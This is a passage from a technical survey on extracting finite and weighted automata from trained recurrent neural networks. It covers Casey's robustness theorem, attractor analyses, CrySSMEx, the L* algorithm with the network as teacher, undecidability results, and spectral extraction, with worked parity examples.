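- **No two sets overlap.** Suppose a vector h were in both S(p) and S(q). Some continuation z is accepted from p and rejected from q. Running the network from h on z gives one answer, which would have to be both.
- **The update respects the sets.** If the DFA goes from q to r on symbol x, the network's update for x takes S(q) into S(r), and even leaves a margin of ε around the result.

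Adding the limit points of each set makes it closed. The sets stay disjoint because the update is continuous and the accepting and rejecting sets are closed.

The same argument limits the number of states. If a network has one hidden unit whose update gives values between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the disturbed values lie between −1.1 and 1.1. At most 11 separate intervals of width 0.2 fit into that range, so the network can robustly perform the computation of a DFA with at most 11 states. More units allow many more states, but always a finite number. Casey therefore concluded, as a corollary, that noisy networks of finite size can only perform finite-state computations. Casey (1998) later acknowledged in *Correction to Proof* that the corollary's proof was technically incorrect because it relied on more than the theorem stated. The correction restates the theorem in more general form and proves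 the corollary from that.

If a DFA has a loop that keeps it in state q when it reads x, the update for x maps S(q) into itself. Repeating x can therefore never carry the hidden state out of S(q), and the states settle towards an *attractor* (a point or set that draws in everything near it) inside the region. For example, in the one-number parity network from earlier, the hidden state approaches 0.9575 or −0.9575 on a long run of 0s, depending on its sign, and jumps between values near these two on a long run of 1s. The network still gives correct outputs if a disturbance of 0.26 pushes the hidden state towards zero at every step, but at 0.3 it eventually makes a mistake.

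The contrived network that only stores its input also has a state map, but it fails under any constant level of noise, so it does not meet Casey's condition. The theorem can therefore distinguish it from a network that does meet the condition, even if their outputs match exactly.

It also changes what chaos implies about a network. An attractor inside a region need not be a single point, so vectors can diverge within the region without affecting the computation. Kolen's second premise can therefore be true of a network even when the third is false.

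According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey also showed that the grid method of Giles and colleagues is consistent, meaning that a finite number of cells is always enough to cover the regions unambiguously. Two disjoint closed regions in a bounded space have a gap between them, and cells smaller than the gap can't touch both. For the two-unit parity network that started at (0.45, 0.55), every q from 6 upwards gives the correct machine. This guarantee has limited practical use because nobody knows the width of the gap in advance, and on a large network the search may not finish even with q = 2.

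### Networks that are accurate but not robust

The theorem requires correct answers on strings of every length, under every disturbance below ε, and a test set cannot establish either condition. Casey defended the noise condition by arguing that computers round their numbers anyway, so only solutions that survive rounding are of interest. But rounding errors in ordinary single-precision arithmetic are below one ten-millionth for values between −1 and 1. If a network tolerates only that much noise, the theorem guarantees only that each region contains a ball of about that size. The regions could still have complicated shapes and lie very close together, in which case neither k-means nor a practical grid would find them.

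For a network that exactly reproduces a minimal machine, Tiňo and colleagues define the region of a machine state q as the set of all hidden vectors that produce the same outputs as q on every input string. The vectors that match q on any single string form an open set, so a small enough change to one of them leaves it in the set. But the region is the intersection of these sets over infinitely many strings, and an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open. If the region is not open, it contains a vector that has vectors with different behaviour arbitrarily close to it, so an arbitrarily small disturbance could cause an error.

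They covered the hidden-state space of small trained networks with a grid of several hundred points per side. They started the network from each point, fed it a set of short strings chosen to tell the machine's states apart, and grouped the points that gave the same outputs. The regions were generally connected and simple in shape. In a two-unit network trained on a three-state machine, each loop had an attracting point inside the region of its state, and for a two-state cycle the network alternated between two attracting points. In a three-unit network, a five-state cycle from another machine produced an attracting orbit of five points.

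This is stronger evidence for clustering than a picture of clustered vectors, because the grouping uses outputs and ignores location. Tiňo and colleagues limit the conclusion to simple tasks. The method also becomes impossible with more units, since a grid with 100 points along each dimension has 10¹⁰⁰ points in 50 dimensions.

Their most useful case is a two-unit network that failed. They trained it on a machine with four states, A to D. An `a` leaves the machine in its current state, and a `b` moves it from A to B, B to C or C to D. The network formed attracting points for A and D but none for B and C. After `b` or `bb`, its hidden state landed close to the boundary between the two basins of attraction, where vectors move away slowly. The outputs were therefore correct for `b` followed by up to eight `a`s and for `bb` followed by up to ten. With more `a`s, the hidden state drifted from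 B's region to D's attracting point, or from C's region to A's. A three-unit network formed all four attracting points and did not have this problem.

A larger example came from a collection of benchmark circuits. Tiňo and colleagues trained a six-unit network on 3,500 strings from a seven-state machine, again with a loop on `a` in every state. Three of the loops were stable. The other four states held for different numbers of consecutive `a`s:

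| Machine state | `a`s before the network's behaviour changes | What it turns into |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | state 2 |
| 5 | 8 | state 1 |
| 1 | 27 | no state of the machine |
| 2 | 40 | no state of the machine |

Extraction with short strings can produce the correct machine from such a network, because the regions behave like states for long enough. This could explain how Wang and colleagues extracted a correct DFA from a grammar 4 network that failed on long strings. The machine describes such a network up to a certain string length, which differs from state to state, so it is neither simply present in the network nor invented by the partition.

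Training can push a network towards the robust case. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a small amount of noise to the activation function. The hidden units tended to compensate by saturating, which moved them towards the ends of their range, and the hidden vectors formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite machine. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, had observed that networks can become true finite automata if trained for long enough, and attributed this to attractors.

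Later researchers largely accepted that a finite machine can be in the network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, call it well established that recurrent networks can reliably represent a DFA's states as regions. They add that networks can also learn languages that no DFA recognises. By Casey's corollary, a network can't recognise such a language robustly on strings of every length, but it may do so well enough on the strings it is tested on.

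### Clusters without learning

Even tight, well-separated clusters may have nothing to do with the task. A network with small random weights already has them before training, because its hidden state depends mostly on the last few symbols.

Take a network with one hidden number that starts at 0. On a `1` it updates by h′ = tanh(0.25h + 0.5), and on a `0` by h′ = tanh(0.25h − 0.5). The factor 0.25 means that each update shrinks the distance between two hidden states to at most a quarter. Two strings with the same last three symbols therefore end at most 1/64 as far apart as they were three steps before, whatever came earlier. After two or more symbols, every hidden state falls into one of four ranges:

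| Last two symbols | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| `11` | 0.527 to 0.566 |
| `01` | 0.344 to 0.392 |
| `10` | −0.392 to −0.344 |
| `00` | −0.566 to −0.527 |

These clusters have clean gaps between them, and each symbol takes all the states in a cluster to a single cluster (a `1` takes `01` to `11`, for example). An extraction method could therefore return a four-state transition diagram with no conflicts. But the network is untrained, and it can't solve parity, because `0011` and `0111` lead to the same cluster and differences from early symbols soon become too small to matter.

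Tiňo and colleagues describe the same starting point in terms of attractors. A network with small initial weights has only one basin of attraction, and it must develop more to store distinct states indefinitely.

So clusters alone are not evidence that the network has learned a machine. Stronger evidence would be that it separates strings with the same recent symbols, as parity requires, or groups strings with different recent symbols. The clusters that Cleeremans and colleagues found provide only the second kind. In Reber's grammar, the last two letters (counting the start of the string as a letter) always determine the node, so a short memory is enough to tell the nodes apart. But the trained network also grouped vectors for the same node when different letters had led there, which fading memory alone doesn't explain.

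### Splitting regions by what they do

Jacobsson's CrySSMEx algorithm (2006) builds a partition from the network's behaviour instead of its geometry. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, describe a variant that works from a recorded set of hidden vectors, inputs and outputs:

1. Put all the hidden vectors in one region.
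2. Look for ambiguous regions, whose vectors give different outputs or move to different regions on the same symbol.
3. Split each ambiguous region so as to separate the vectors that behave differently.
4. Merge regions if the record contains no evidence that their future outputs could differ.
5. Repeat until every region has one output and at most one next region for each symbol.

On a network that has learned grammar 5 (an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s), the first split separates accepting from rejecting vectors. The rejecting region is still ambiguous, because a `0` takes some of its vectors to the accepting region and leaves others in the rejecting one. Splitting on that difference isolates the vectors with an odd number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A `1` takes the remaining rejecting vectors to two different regions, so they are split once more, which gives four regions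 with no ambiguity. This is the procedure for minimizing a DFA, applied to vectors instead of states.

Jacobsson and colleagues used CrySSMEx on a network that predicts the next word of a sentence. They recorded the network on 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman" and reduced its output to five classes of predicted word. The first split gave a machine with five regions, one per class. In this machine, the word "that" was followed at random by a prediction of a singular or a plural verb. The network itself always predicted the verb form that agreed with the noun, but the machine looked random because the region before "that" mixed singular and plural nouns. Kolen had warned about this kind of apparent randomness. A majority vote would have hidden it, but CrySSMEx uses it as the signal to split a region, and the next machine had seven regions.

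CrySSMEx therefore answers Kolen's complaint that extraction ignores the definition of a state. It doesn't establish that a finite machine exists, because it only removes ambiguity from the recorded data, and enough regions can make any finite record unambiguous, even one from a chaotic system. In the doubling map, 0.3000 and 0.3001 produce the same first eleven labels, so they need separate regions only once the recording includes the twelfth. Extracting again from longer and longer recordings would be a more informative check. If the number of regions levels off, that is evidence for a finite machine, and if it keeps growing, the earlier machines were products of the sample.

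Missing data can also cause false merges. If no transitions out of a region were recorded, there is no evidence that the region differs from others with the same output. The variant merges chains of regions in which each pair of neighbours looks compatible, even when the two ends are known to differ. Jacobsson and colleagues acknowledge that a region with no recorded transitions could collapse the whole machine into one state, though this did not happen in their experiment.

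The recurrent layer in their network had 1,000 units with random connections that training never changed. Only the layers that turned the hidden state into a prediction were trained. The extracted regions group the recurrent layer's hidden states by the predictions that the trained layers made from them. The machine can describe the whole network's behaviour on those 200 sentences well, but the recurrent layer did not learn its transitions.

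## Learning an automaton by querying the network

An algorithm can also build a DFA by choosing strings, running the network on them and recording whether it accepts them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this in 2018 with L*, which Angluin published in 1987 as a way to learn any regular language. They still use the network's hidden vectors, but only to check the DFAs that L* proposes. L* needs a *teacher*, a source that can answer two kinds of question, which Angluin calls queries:

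- **Membership query:** does this string belong to the language?
- **Equivalence query:** does this DFA recognise the language? If it doesn't, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a string on which the two disagree.

### The table of prefixes and suffixes

L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. The cell in row u and column v is 1 if the string uv belongs to the language and 0 otherwise. If two rows differ in some column, that suffix distinguishes the two prefixes, so L* treats each distinct row as a state.

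For parity, L* starts with the empty string ε as its only prefix and only suffix. To find the transitions it also fills in rows for ε followed by each symbol. The row for `0` is the same as the row for ε, so a `0` leads back to the same state. The row for `1` is new, so `1` becomes a second state, and L* extends it by each symbol in turn:

| Prefix | Cell for suffix ε | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
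| ε | 0 | first state (*even*) |
| `1` | 1 | second state (*odd*) |
| `0` | 0 | *even* stays *even* on `0` |
| `10` | 1 | *odd* stays *odd* on `0` |
| `11` | 0 | *odd* goes to *even* on `1` |

Every extension now has the same row as some state, so the table is called *closed*. L* builds the even–odd DFA from the table and submits it as an equivalence query, which the teacher accepts. The process takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

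Parity is unusually easy because the accept or reject label alone separates its two states. In grammar 5 (an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s), three of the four states reject, so L* needs longer suffixes to tell them apart. Its first hypothesis has only two states, represented by ε and `0`. Both symbols lead from the accepting state to the rejecting state. In the rejecting state, `0` leads back to the accepting state and `1` leaves the state unchanged.

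This DFA wrongly rejects `11`. Suppose the teacher returns that string. The hypothesis treats `1` and `0` as the same state, but the suffix `1` separates them, because `11` is in the language and `01` isn't. L* adds `1` as a column and gets a third state. The next hypothesis wrongly accepts `010`, which leads to the suffix `0` and a fourth state:

| State | Suffix ε | Suffix `1` | Suffix `0` |
|---|---|---|---|
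| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `0` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `1` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `01` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can find the useful suffix in a counterexample by replacing longer and longer prefixes of it. Each prefix is replaced with the string that represents the hypothesis state it reaches, and the learner makes a membership query on the result. The query returns the correct answer for the counterexample when nothing has been replaced, and the hypothesis's answer when everything has. These answers differ, so the result must change at some step, and the part of the counterexample not yet replaced at that step is the new suffix.

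Each counterexample handled this way adds at least one state, and no two states stand for the same class of indistinguishable prefixes. The learner therefore needs at most n − 1 counterexamples for a language with n classes.

### Using the network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. The table therefore describes the language the network accepts, which may not be the one it was trained on.

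Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can run the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the hypothesis with a second machine, which they build by Omlin and Giles's procedure from a partition of the hidden-state space. The partition starts as a single region. They explore the two machines in parallel and record which hypothesis state goes with each region. If the machines are equivalent, each region goes with exactly one hypothesis state, because the hypothesis is minimal. Two kinds of conflict can come up:

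- **The network and the hypothesis give different labels after the same string.** That string is a counterexample, and L* gets it back.
- **Two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states.** Some suffix s is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other, so Weiss and colleagues run the network on w₁s and w₂s. If it disagrees with the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the two hidden vectors behave differently and don't belong in one region, so the region has to be split.

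The method splits a region by training a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. This version of the SVM allows curved boundaries. Each split adds one region, and the exploration then starts again.

The one-number parity network from earlier provides an example. Suppose L* has proposed the even–odd DFA and the partition still has one region. The start vector, −0.5, is paired with the DFA state *even*. Reading a `1` takes the network to 0.762, which is in the same region, but takes the DFA to *odd*. The empty suffix separates *even* from *odd*, so the strings to check are ε and `1`. The network rejects ε and accepts `1`, as the DFA does, so the error is in the partition. Adding a boundary between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a positive and a negative region. The second exploration finds no conflict, and the teacher accepts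 the DFA.

### Two guarantees and a weak stopping rule

Weiss and colleagues state two guarantees. First, concrete inputs to the network justify every state of the extracted DFA. For any two states, the table contains two prefixes that the network classified differently once the same suffix was appended to both. A bad partition therefore can't add states, and the DFA can't have more states than the minimal DFA for the network's own language (if one exists). Second, concrete inputs also justify every split of the partition, which keeps the number of regions small however many hidden units there are.

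Neither guarantee rules out a DFA with too few states. The process stops when the hypothesis and the region machine agree, but Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that either agrees with the network.

Grammar 5 shows that this can fail badly even when the network has learned the language perfectly. In this example, L*'s first hypothesis has two states, and the partition has one accepting and one rejecting region. The strings `0` and `1` both lead to the rejecting region and the rejecting state, so there is no conflict. The exploration follows only the first vector to reach each region, which for the rejecting region is the one for `0`. From there, `00` leads to the accepting region and `01` stays in the rejecting one, as the hypothesis predicts. The exploration ends without running the network on `10` or `11`, both of which the hypothesis gets wrong, so the teacher accepts a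 two-state DFA for a language that needs four states.

Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. The first split is much more aggressive than the later ones and cuts the space along the ten dimensions where the conflicting vectors differ most. The teacher also checks one accepted and one rejected string at every equivalence query. In the extended version of the paper (2022), they replace these two strings with 100 short random strings for small regular languages, and the teacher checks them before accepting any DFA.

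They also tested the method with and without these precautions on 180 networks, in 18 settings that differ in architecture, network size and target language. With the precautions, the extracted DFAs matched the networks on at least 99% of test strings in 16 of the 18 settings. Without them, the match was between 54% and 75%, and in 17 settings the DFAs had about two states on average. Agreement between the hypothesis and the partition is therefore a poor stopping rule on its own, and much of the method's success depends on how it starts.

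### Small regular languages

For the Tomita grammars, Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU (gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM without the separate cell state) per grammar, with two layers of 100 units. The method recovered the correct DFA for all seven, in under 2 seconds each. This is weak evidence that the partition helps, because in the extended version of the paper, L* also recovered all seven from a new set of networks when the teacher answered equivalence queries with random strings alone, taking about 10 seconds per grammar.

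A harder test used 54 networks, each trained on a different random language whose minimal DFA had five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the teacher accepted the target language's DFA in 36 runs. One LSTM run stopped too early, when the teacher accepted a two-state DFA for a five-state target. Runs that timed out often returned DFAs that were too large but very accurate. One had 155 states for a ten-state target and belonged to a group of three DFAs whose average agreement with their networks was about 99.9%.

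The first guarantee means that such a DFA is no more complicated than the network requires. But if a network makes a few scattered errors, an exact description has to include them, and each may need several states. This makes L* slow on imperfect networks. When Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds on a set of imperfectly trained networks, the DFAs became only slightly more accurate. Each 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single update of the table, while the average equivalence query took under 1.5 seconds.

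They also ran k-means on the 180 networks, with up to 31 clusters. It did about as well as their method on GRUs trained on five-state languages. On LSTMs, its average match on strings of length 10 ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the setting, compared with 92% to 100% for their method. They don't explain why the two architectures differed.

### Balanced parentheses

The partition's advantage over random strings is clearest on balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of parentheses and lower-case letters, where the letters have no effect. No DFA recognises this language, but one with d + 2 states can handle nesting up to depth d. It needs a state for each depth from 0 to d and one for strings that can no longer be accepted.

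In both extractions L* proposed DFAs that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. The counterexamples were nearly as short as possible: `(())`, then `((()))`, then `(((())))`. Each run had 400 seconds:

| Network | Greatest depth, with partition | Greatest depth, random strings | Match on training strings, with partition | Match on training strings, random strings |
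|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 | 3 | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Random sampling is a poor way to find counterexamples because random strings rarely contain deep nesting. With 28 symbols, only one of the roughly 480 million strings of length 6, `((()))`, is balanced and reaches depth 3. The random search on the LSTM took 231 seconds to find its third and last counterexample, a string of more than 20 symbols, mostly letters.

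The second-to-last counterexample from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next DFA resembled the earlier ones but no longer recognised balanced parentheses to any fixed depth. After training, the network had 100% accuracy on about 44,700 strings, with nesting up to depth 11.

The steady increase in depth doesn't show how these networks track depth. A network with a separate cluster of hidden states for each depth could give the same answers on all these strings as one that counts up and down along a continuous scale. Extraction would then produce the same sequence of DFAs from both.

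### When the correct DFA is the wrong answer

In another experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. The network was 100% accurate on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After two counterexamples and 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct DFA for this language, but after another 85 seconds of exploration the teacher found a third counterexample, `aca11`, which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The run timed out with a DFA of 118 states that matched the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings.

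Someone who wanted the language would have done better to stop after 9.5 seconds, but the 118-state DFA represents the network more closely. Zhou described this choice between accuracy and fidelity.

The email LSTM, which accepted `25.net` despite perfect training and test scores, is a more extreme case. Weiss and colleagues supplied one of the first eight counterexamples at the start. The network wrongly accepts three of the eight (`25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`), and the other five only corrected the hypothesis automaton. The method found `25.net` in less than 5 seconds, while random search ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the supplied one.

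The result was useless as a model of the network, however. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next update didn't finish in time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can represent what this network learned. The counterexamples are still useful for exposing the network's mistakes, because anyone can confirm an error by running the network on `25.net`.

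### States defined by answers

Each state of the extracted DFA is a row of answers to membership queries, defined without reference to the network's hidden vectors. The abstract of the 2018 paper therefore claims too much when it calls the DFA one "describing the state dynamics" of the network.

L* fills in the same table and proposes the same even–odd DFA for the one-number parity network and for the contrived network that only stores its input and leaves the parity calculation to the output function, because the two networks agree on every string. The hidden vectors can affect only which counterexamples the teacher finds and when it stops looking. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues describe the partition as mainly a tool for refining the L* hypotheses. When time runs out, they return the hypothesis because it is more accurate than the region machine, although only the region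 machine describes where the hidden vectors lie.

If the learned DFA has n states, the network has at least n different hidden states, because two prefixes that lead to the same hidden state would get the same answer with every suffix.

A network can have more distinct internal states than the DFA that L* extracts from it. For LSTMs with 50 units per layer and target languages with five-state DFAs, L* returned DFAs with 10.8 states on average. Omlin and Giles's grid method, with each dimension split in two, produced automata with nearly 17,000 states from the same networks, and these also matched the networks on the test strings. The extra states may reflect redundant states in the network or only the way the grid divides the state space, but L* would return the same small DFA in either case.

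A final exploration without conflicts links each region it reached to a single DFA state. These links are a candidate state map, but the exploration follows only one vector from each region, so they would need to be checked on many more vectors.

### Can anyone decide equivalence?

Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries because they think exact answers are probably intractable to compute. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves several results about how hard such questions are for networks that predict the next symbol, and so give every string a weight, rather than networks that accept or reject strings.

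The central result covers networks with one hidden layer, rational weights, exact arithmetic and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. No algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic automaton, whether they give all strings the same weight. (A probabilistic automaton has a probability for each transition and for stopping in each state.)

The proof uses Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, in which a network simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, by storing the machine's memory in the digits of its hidden values. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the simulated machine halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera set the output weights so that, while this unit is 0, the network gives probability ½ to another `a` and ½ to stopping. A string of n `a`s then has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A one-state automaton assigns this weight for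 every n, so the network is equivalent to it exactly if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

The other results depend on the type of network and on whether there is a limit on string length:

| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the network and a probabilistic automaton agree on all strings? | ReLU | undecidable |
| Do they agree on all strings up to a given length? | ReLU | EXP-hard |
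| Does a given DFA accept any string whose weight in the network is at least c? | ReLU | undecidable |
| Do their weights differ by more than c on any string? | any computable activation, weights adding up to 1 | decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string up to a given length? | any computable activation, weights adding up to 1 | NP-hard |

EXP-hard problems provably need more than polynomial time in the worst case, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A simple algorithm for the decidable case checks strings one by one until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both the network and the automaton. No remaining string can have a weight above c in either, so its two weights cannot differ by more than c. The NP-hardness proof uses a network that does not use its hidden state, so the result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and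 networks with finite precision.

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can decide if the strings with weight at least c form the language of a given DFA, a question closer to the setting of Weiss and colleagues. Their third result seems to imply that no algorithm can. If one existed, applying it to the DFA that rejects everything would show whether any string has weight at least c. This is equivalent to their third question for a DFA that accepts everything, which their proof shows to be undecidable.

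The undecidability results hold only for networks with unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many hidden states, so in principle a program could check them all and compare the network with a DFA. But 50 hidden values of 32 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, which is far too many to check in practice.

L* can also be applied to a next-symbol predictor if the predictor is first turned into an acceptor. Weiss and colleagues choose a threshold t and accept a string if the network gives a probability of at least t to each of its symbols in turn and then to stopping. With t = 0.1, they extracted DFAs from an LSTM trained on strings of `a`s followed by equally many `b`s, and the DFAs were correct for up to 20 of each. The accepted language depends on the user's choice of threshold. Later variants of L* keep the probabilities and return weighted automata instead.

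### Random strings with a guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, answer equivalence queries only by testing random strings. This method needs no access to hidden vectors, so it works on any network, and it allows a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee.

Suppose the hypothesis and the network disagree on more than a share ε of the strings drawn from some distribution. The chance that m independent random strings all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

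m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 strings. L* usually makes several equivalence queries, and each is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis. One remedy is to limit the probability of this to δ/2ⁱ at the i-th query, which keeps the total below δ. The first query then needs 530 strings and the tenth 1,154. If L* stops, one can be 99% confident that the DFA matches the network on at least 99% of strings from that distribution.

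The number of strings doesn't depend on the size of the network or the DFA, but the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution. If every symbol is equally likely, a DFA that handles parentheses only to depth 2 can easily pass, because deeper balanced strings are rare. Sampling from a distribution that favours balanced strings would reveal the error, but choosing one requires knowing roughly what to look for. For next-symbol predictors, Weiss and colleagues suggest drawing strings from the network's own predictions, though this can produce very long counterexamples.

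Random search and the partition miss different errors. The partition failed to reject the two-state DFA for grammar 5, but that DFA is wrong on half of all strings of length 2, so a few short random strings would reveal the error. On parentheses and email addresses, the partition found disagreements that random search missed. It therefore makes sense to use both, as the extended version does for small languages, although 100 random strings are too few for a strong PAC guarantee.

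### Cheaper splits

*Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2026) keeps L* but replaces the support vector machine with a simpler rule. When two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ conflict, the method cuts their region halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them. Each vector in the region is then grouped with the nearer of the two. In the parity example, the vectors −0.5 and 0.762 give a cut at 0.131. Computing the cut takes one subtraction and one average, and no classifier has to be trained.

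They tested this method on LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, trained on the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, with a limit of 10 seconds per extraction. The DFA matched the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result was for the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA has to remember the last five symbols to recognise it, which takes 32 states. The LSTM was 99% accurate on this language, but the extracted DFA had only 28 states when time ran out and matched the network on 68% of strings.

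These scores are easier to achieve than they look, because the extraction had already checked some of the test strings. The test set contained all strings up to 15 symbols (10 for languages with three symbols), and the equivalence queries work through the same strings in order until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues tested some of their DFAs on random strings of length 1,000.

The gain in speed is better supported. Repeating the extractions with support vector machines (SVMs) took significantly longer for LSTMs (p = 0.004) and, less clearly, for GRUs (p = 0.046). Most runs hit the 10-second limit with both methods, so total time is a crude measure, but the time until the last split or counterexample shows the same pattern. Starting from k-means clusters avoided some splits but saved no total time, because the clustering took as long as it saved. Wickramasinghe and colleagues call the accuracy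 comparable to the SVM method's, but they report only times for their own SVM runs.

They also conclude that if a network reaches 100% accuracy in training and testing, the extracted DFA exactly represents the language the network was trained on. This can't hold in general, because the email LSTM had perfect scores but wrongly accepted `25.net`. Their grammar 5 LSTM produced a plausible but wrong DFA, which has four states, as many as the correct one, but recognises a different language. The network classified only 83% of strings correctly, and the DFA reproduced all of its answers, including the errors.

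## Extracting weighted automata by spectral methods

Most recurrent networks in practical use output a probability for each possible next symbol, or a score such as how positive a review is, rather than accepting or rejecting strings. A DFA can represent such a network only after someone chooses a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 treats outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

A weighted automaton keeps the numbers. It has a start vector α, an end vector β and one square matrix for each symbol. Its value on a string of n symbols is

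f(x₁x₂…xₙ) = αᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₙ β,

where Mᵢ is the matrix for the i-th symbol. The vectors have one entry per state. Multiplying αᵀ by the matrices for a prefix gives a row vector, the automaton's *configuration* after that prefix, which can put weight on several states at once. A DFA is the special case in which the configuration always has a single 1 and is otherwise 0.

Having finitely many states therefore restricts a weighted automaton less than it restricts a DFA. For example, a weighted automaton with two states can start with the configuration (1, 0), add the first entry to the second on each `0`, and subtract it on each `1`. The second entry is then the number of 0s minus the number of 1s. If the automaton outputs that entry, its value is 0 exactly on the strings with equally many of each, a language that no DFA recognises.

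### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The *Hankel matrix* of a function f on strings has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, with f(uv) as the entry in row u and column v. L*'s table is a finite piece of this matrix with entries 0 and 1. For a network that predicts the next symbol, f(w) is the probability of the string w, which is the product of the probabilities the network gives to each symbol in turn and to stopping at the end.

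Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, credit the central theorem to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). A weighted automaton can compute f if and only if the Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the rank is then the number of states in the smallest such automaton. (The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.)

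One half of the proof is short. If an automaton with n states computes f, then f(uv) is the product of a row of n entries, the configuration after u, and a column of n entries that depends only on v. The matrix is therefore the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n. The other half of the proof follows from the spectral algorithm.

The minimal DFA has one state for each distinct row, but the smallest weighted automaton needs only one for each linearly independent row, so it can have fewer states. Suppose a network outputs 1 when its input contains an even number of `1`s and −1 when it contains an odd number. The matrix has two distinct rows, but one is −1 times the other, so its rank is 1. A weighted automaton with a single state computes this function by multiplying its weight by −1 at every `1`.

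### The spectral algorithm

In *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) adapted an algorithm that estimates the Hankel matrix from a sample of strings. Their version fills in the matrix by querying a trained network, without looking at its hidden states.

Let H be a finite block of the Hankel matrix with the same rank r as the whole. Any such block can be written as a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. Read each row of P as the configuration after one prefix, and each column of S as what a suffix does to a configuration. Now let Hₓ be the block whose entries are f(uxv), with the symbol x inserted between prefix and suffix. If an automaton has these configurations, then

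Hₓ = P Mₓ S, and so Mₓ = P⁺ Hₓ S⁺.

P⁺ and S⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which undo the multiplication by P and S. The row of H for the empty prefix equals αᵀS and the column for the empty suffix equals Pβ, so the same trick gives α and β. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, both including the empty string ε. Ayache and colleagues generate random strings and keep all their prefixes and suffixes.
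2. Run the network on every string uv and every string uxv to fill in H and the blocks Hₓ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of H. This writes H as a sum of rank-one matrices, each multiplied by a number called its singular value, from largest to smallest. Keep the r largest terms, which give the closest matrix of rank r in squared error, and split the result into P and S.
4. Compute α, β and the matrices Mₓ from the formulas.

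With a real network, the small singular values are rarely exactly 0, so the user has to choose r. This choice fixes the number of states.

### A worked example

Take the one-number parity network from earlier and change its output to 0.8 when the number of 1s is odd and 0.2 when it is even. With ε and `1` as both prefixes and suffixes, H is:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix `1` |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.8 |
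| `1` | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The singular values are 1 and 0.6. The first term of the decomposition has 0.5 in every cell. The second has −0.3 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, and the two add up to H. Splitting them gives

P = [0.707, 0.424; 0.707, −0.424] and S = [0.707, 0.707; −0.707, 0.707],

with a semicolon between rows. The start vector is the first row of P, (0.707, 0.424), and the end vector is the first column of S, (0.707, −0.707). Inserting a `0` changes no value, so M₀ leaves the configuration alone. M₁ has to take the first row of P to the second, and the second back to the first. It does so by keeping the first entry and reversing the sign of the second.

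The automaton's value on `1` is 0.707 × 0.707 + (−0.424) × (−0.707) = 0.8, and its value on `11` is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The automaton is correct on strings of every length, although the queries covered only strings of up to three symbols.

The choice of prefixes affects how many states the algorithm finds. With ε and `0` as the prefixes, both rows would be (0.2, 0.8), so the rank would be 1 and the algorithm would miss the second state.

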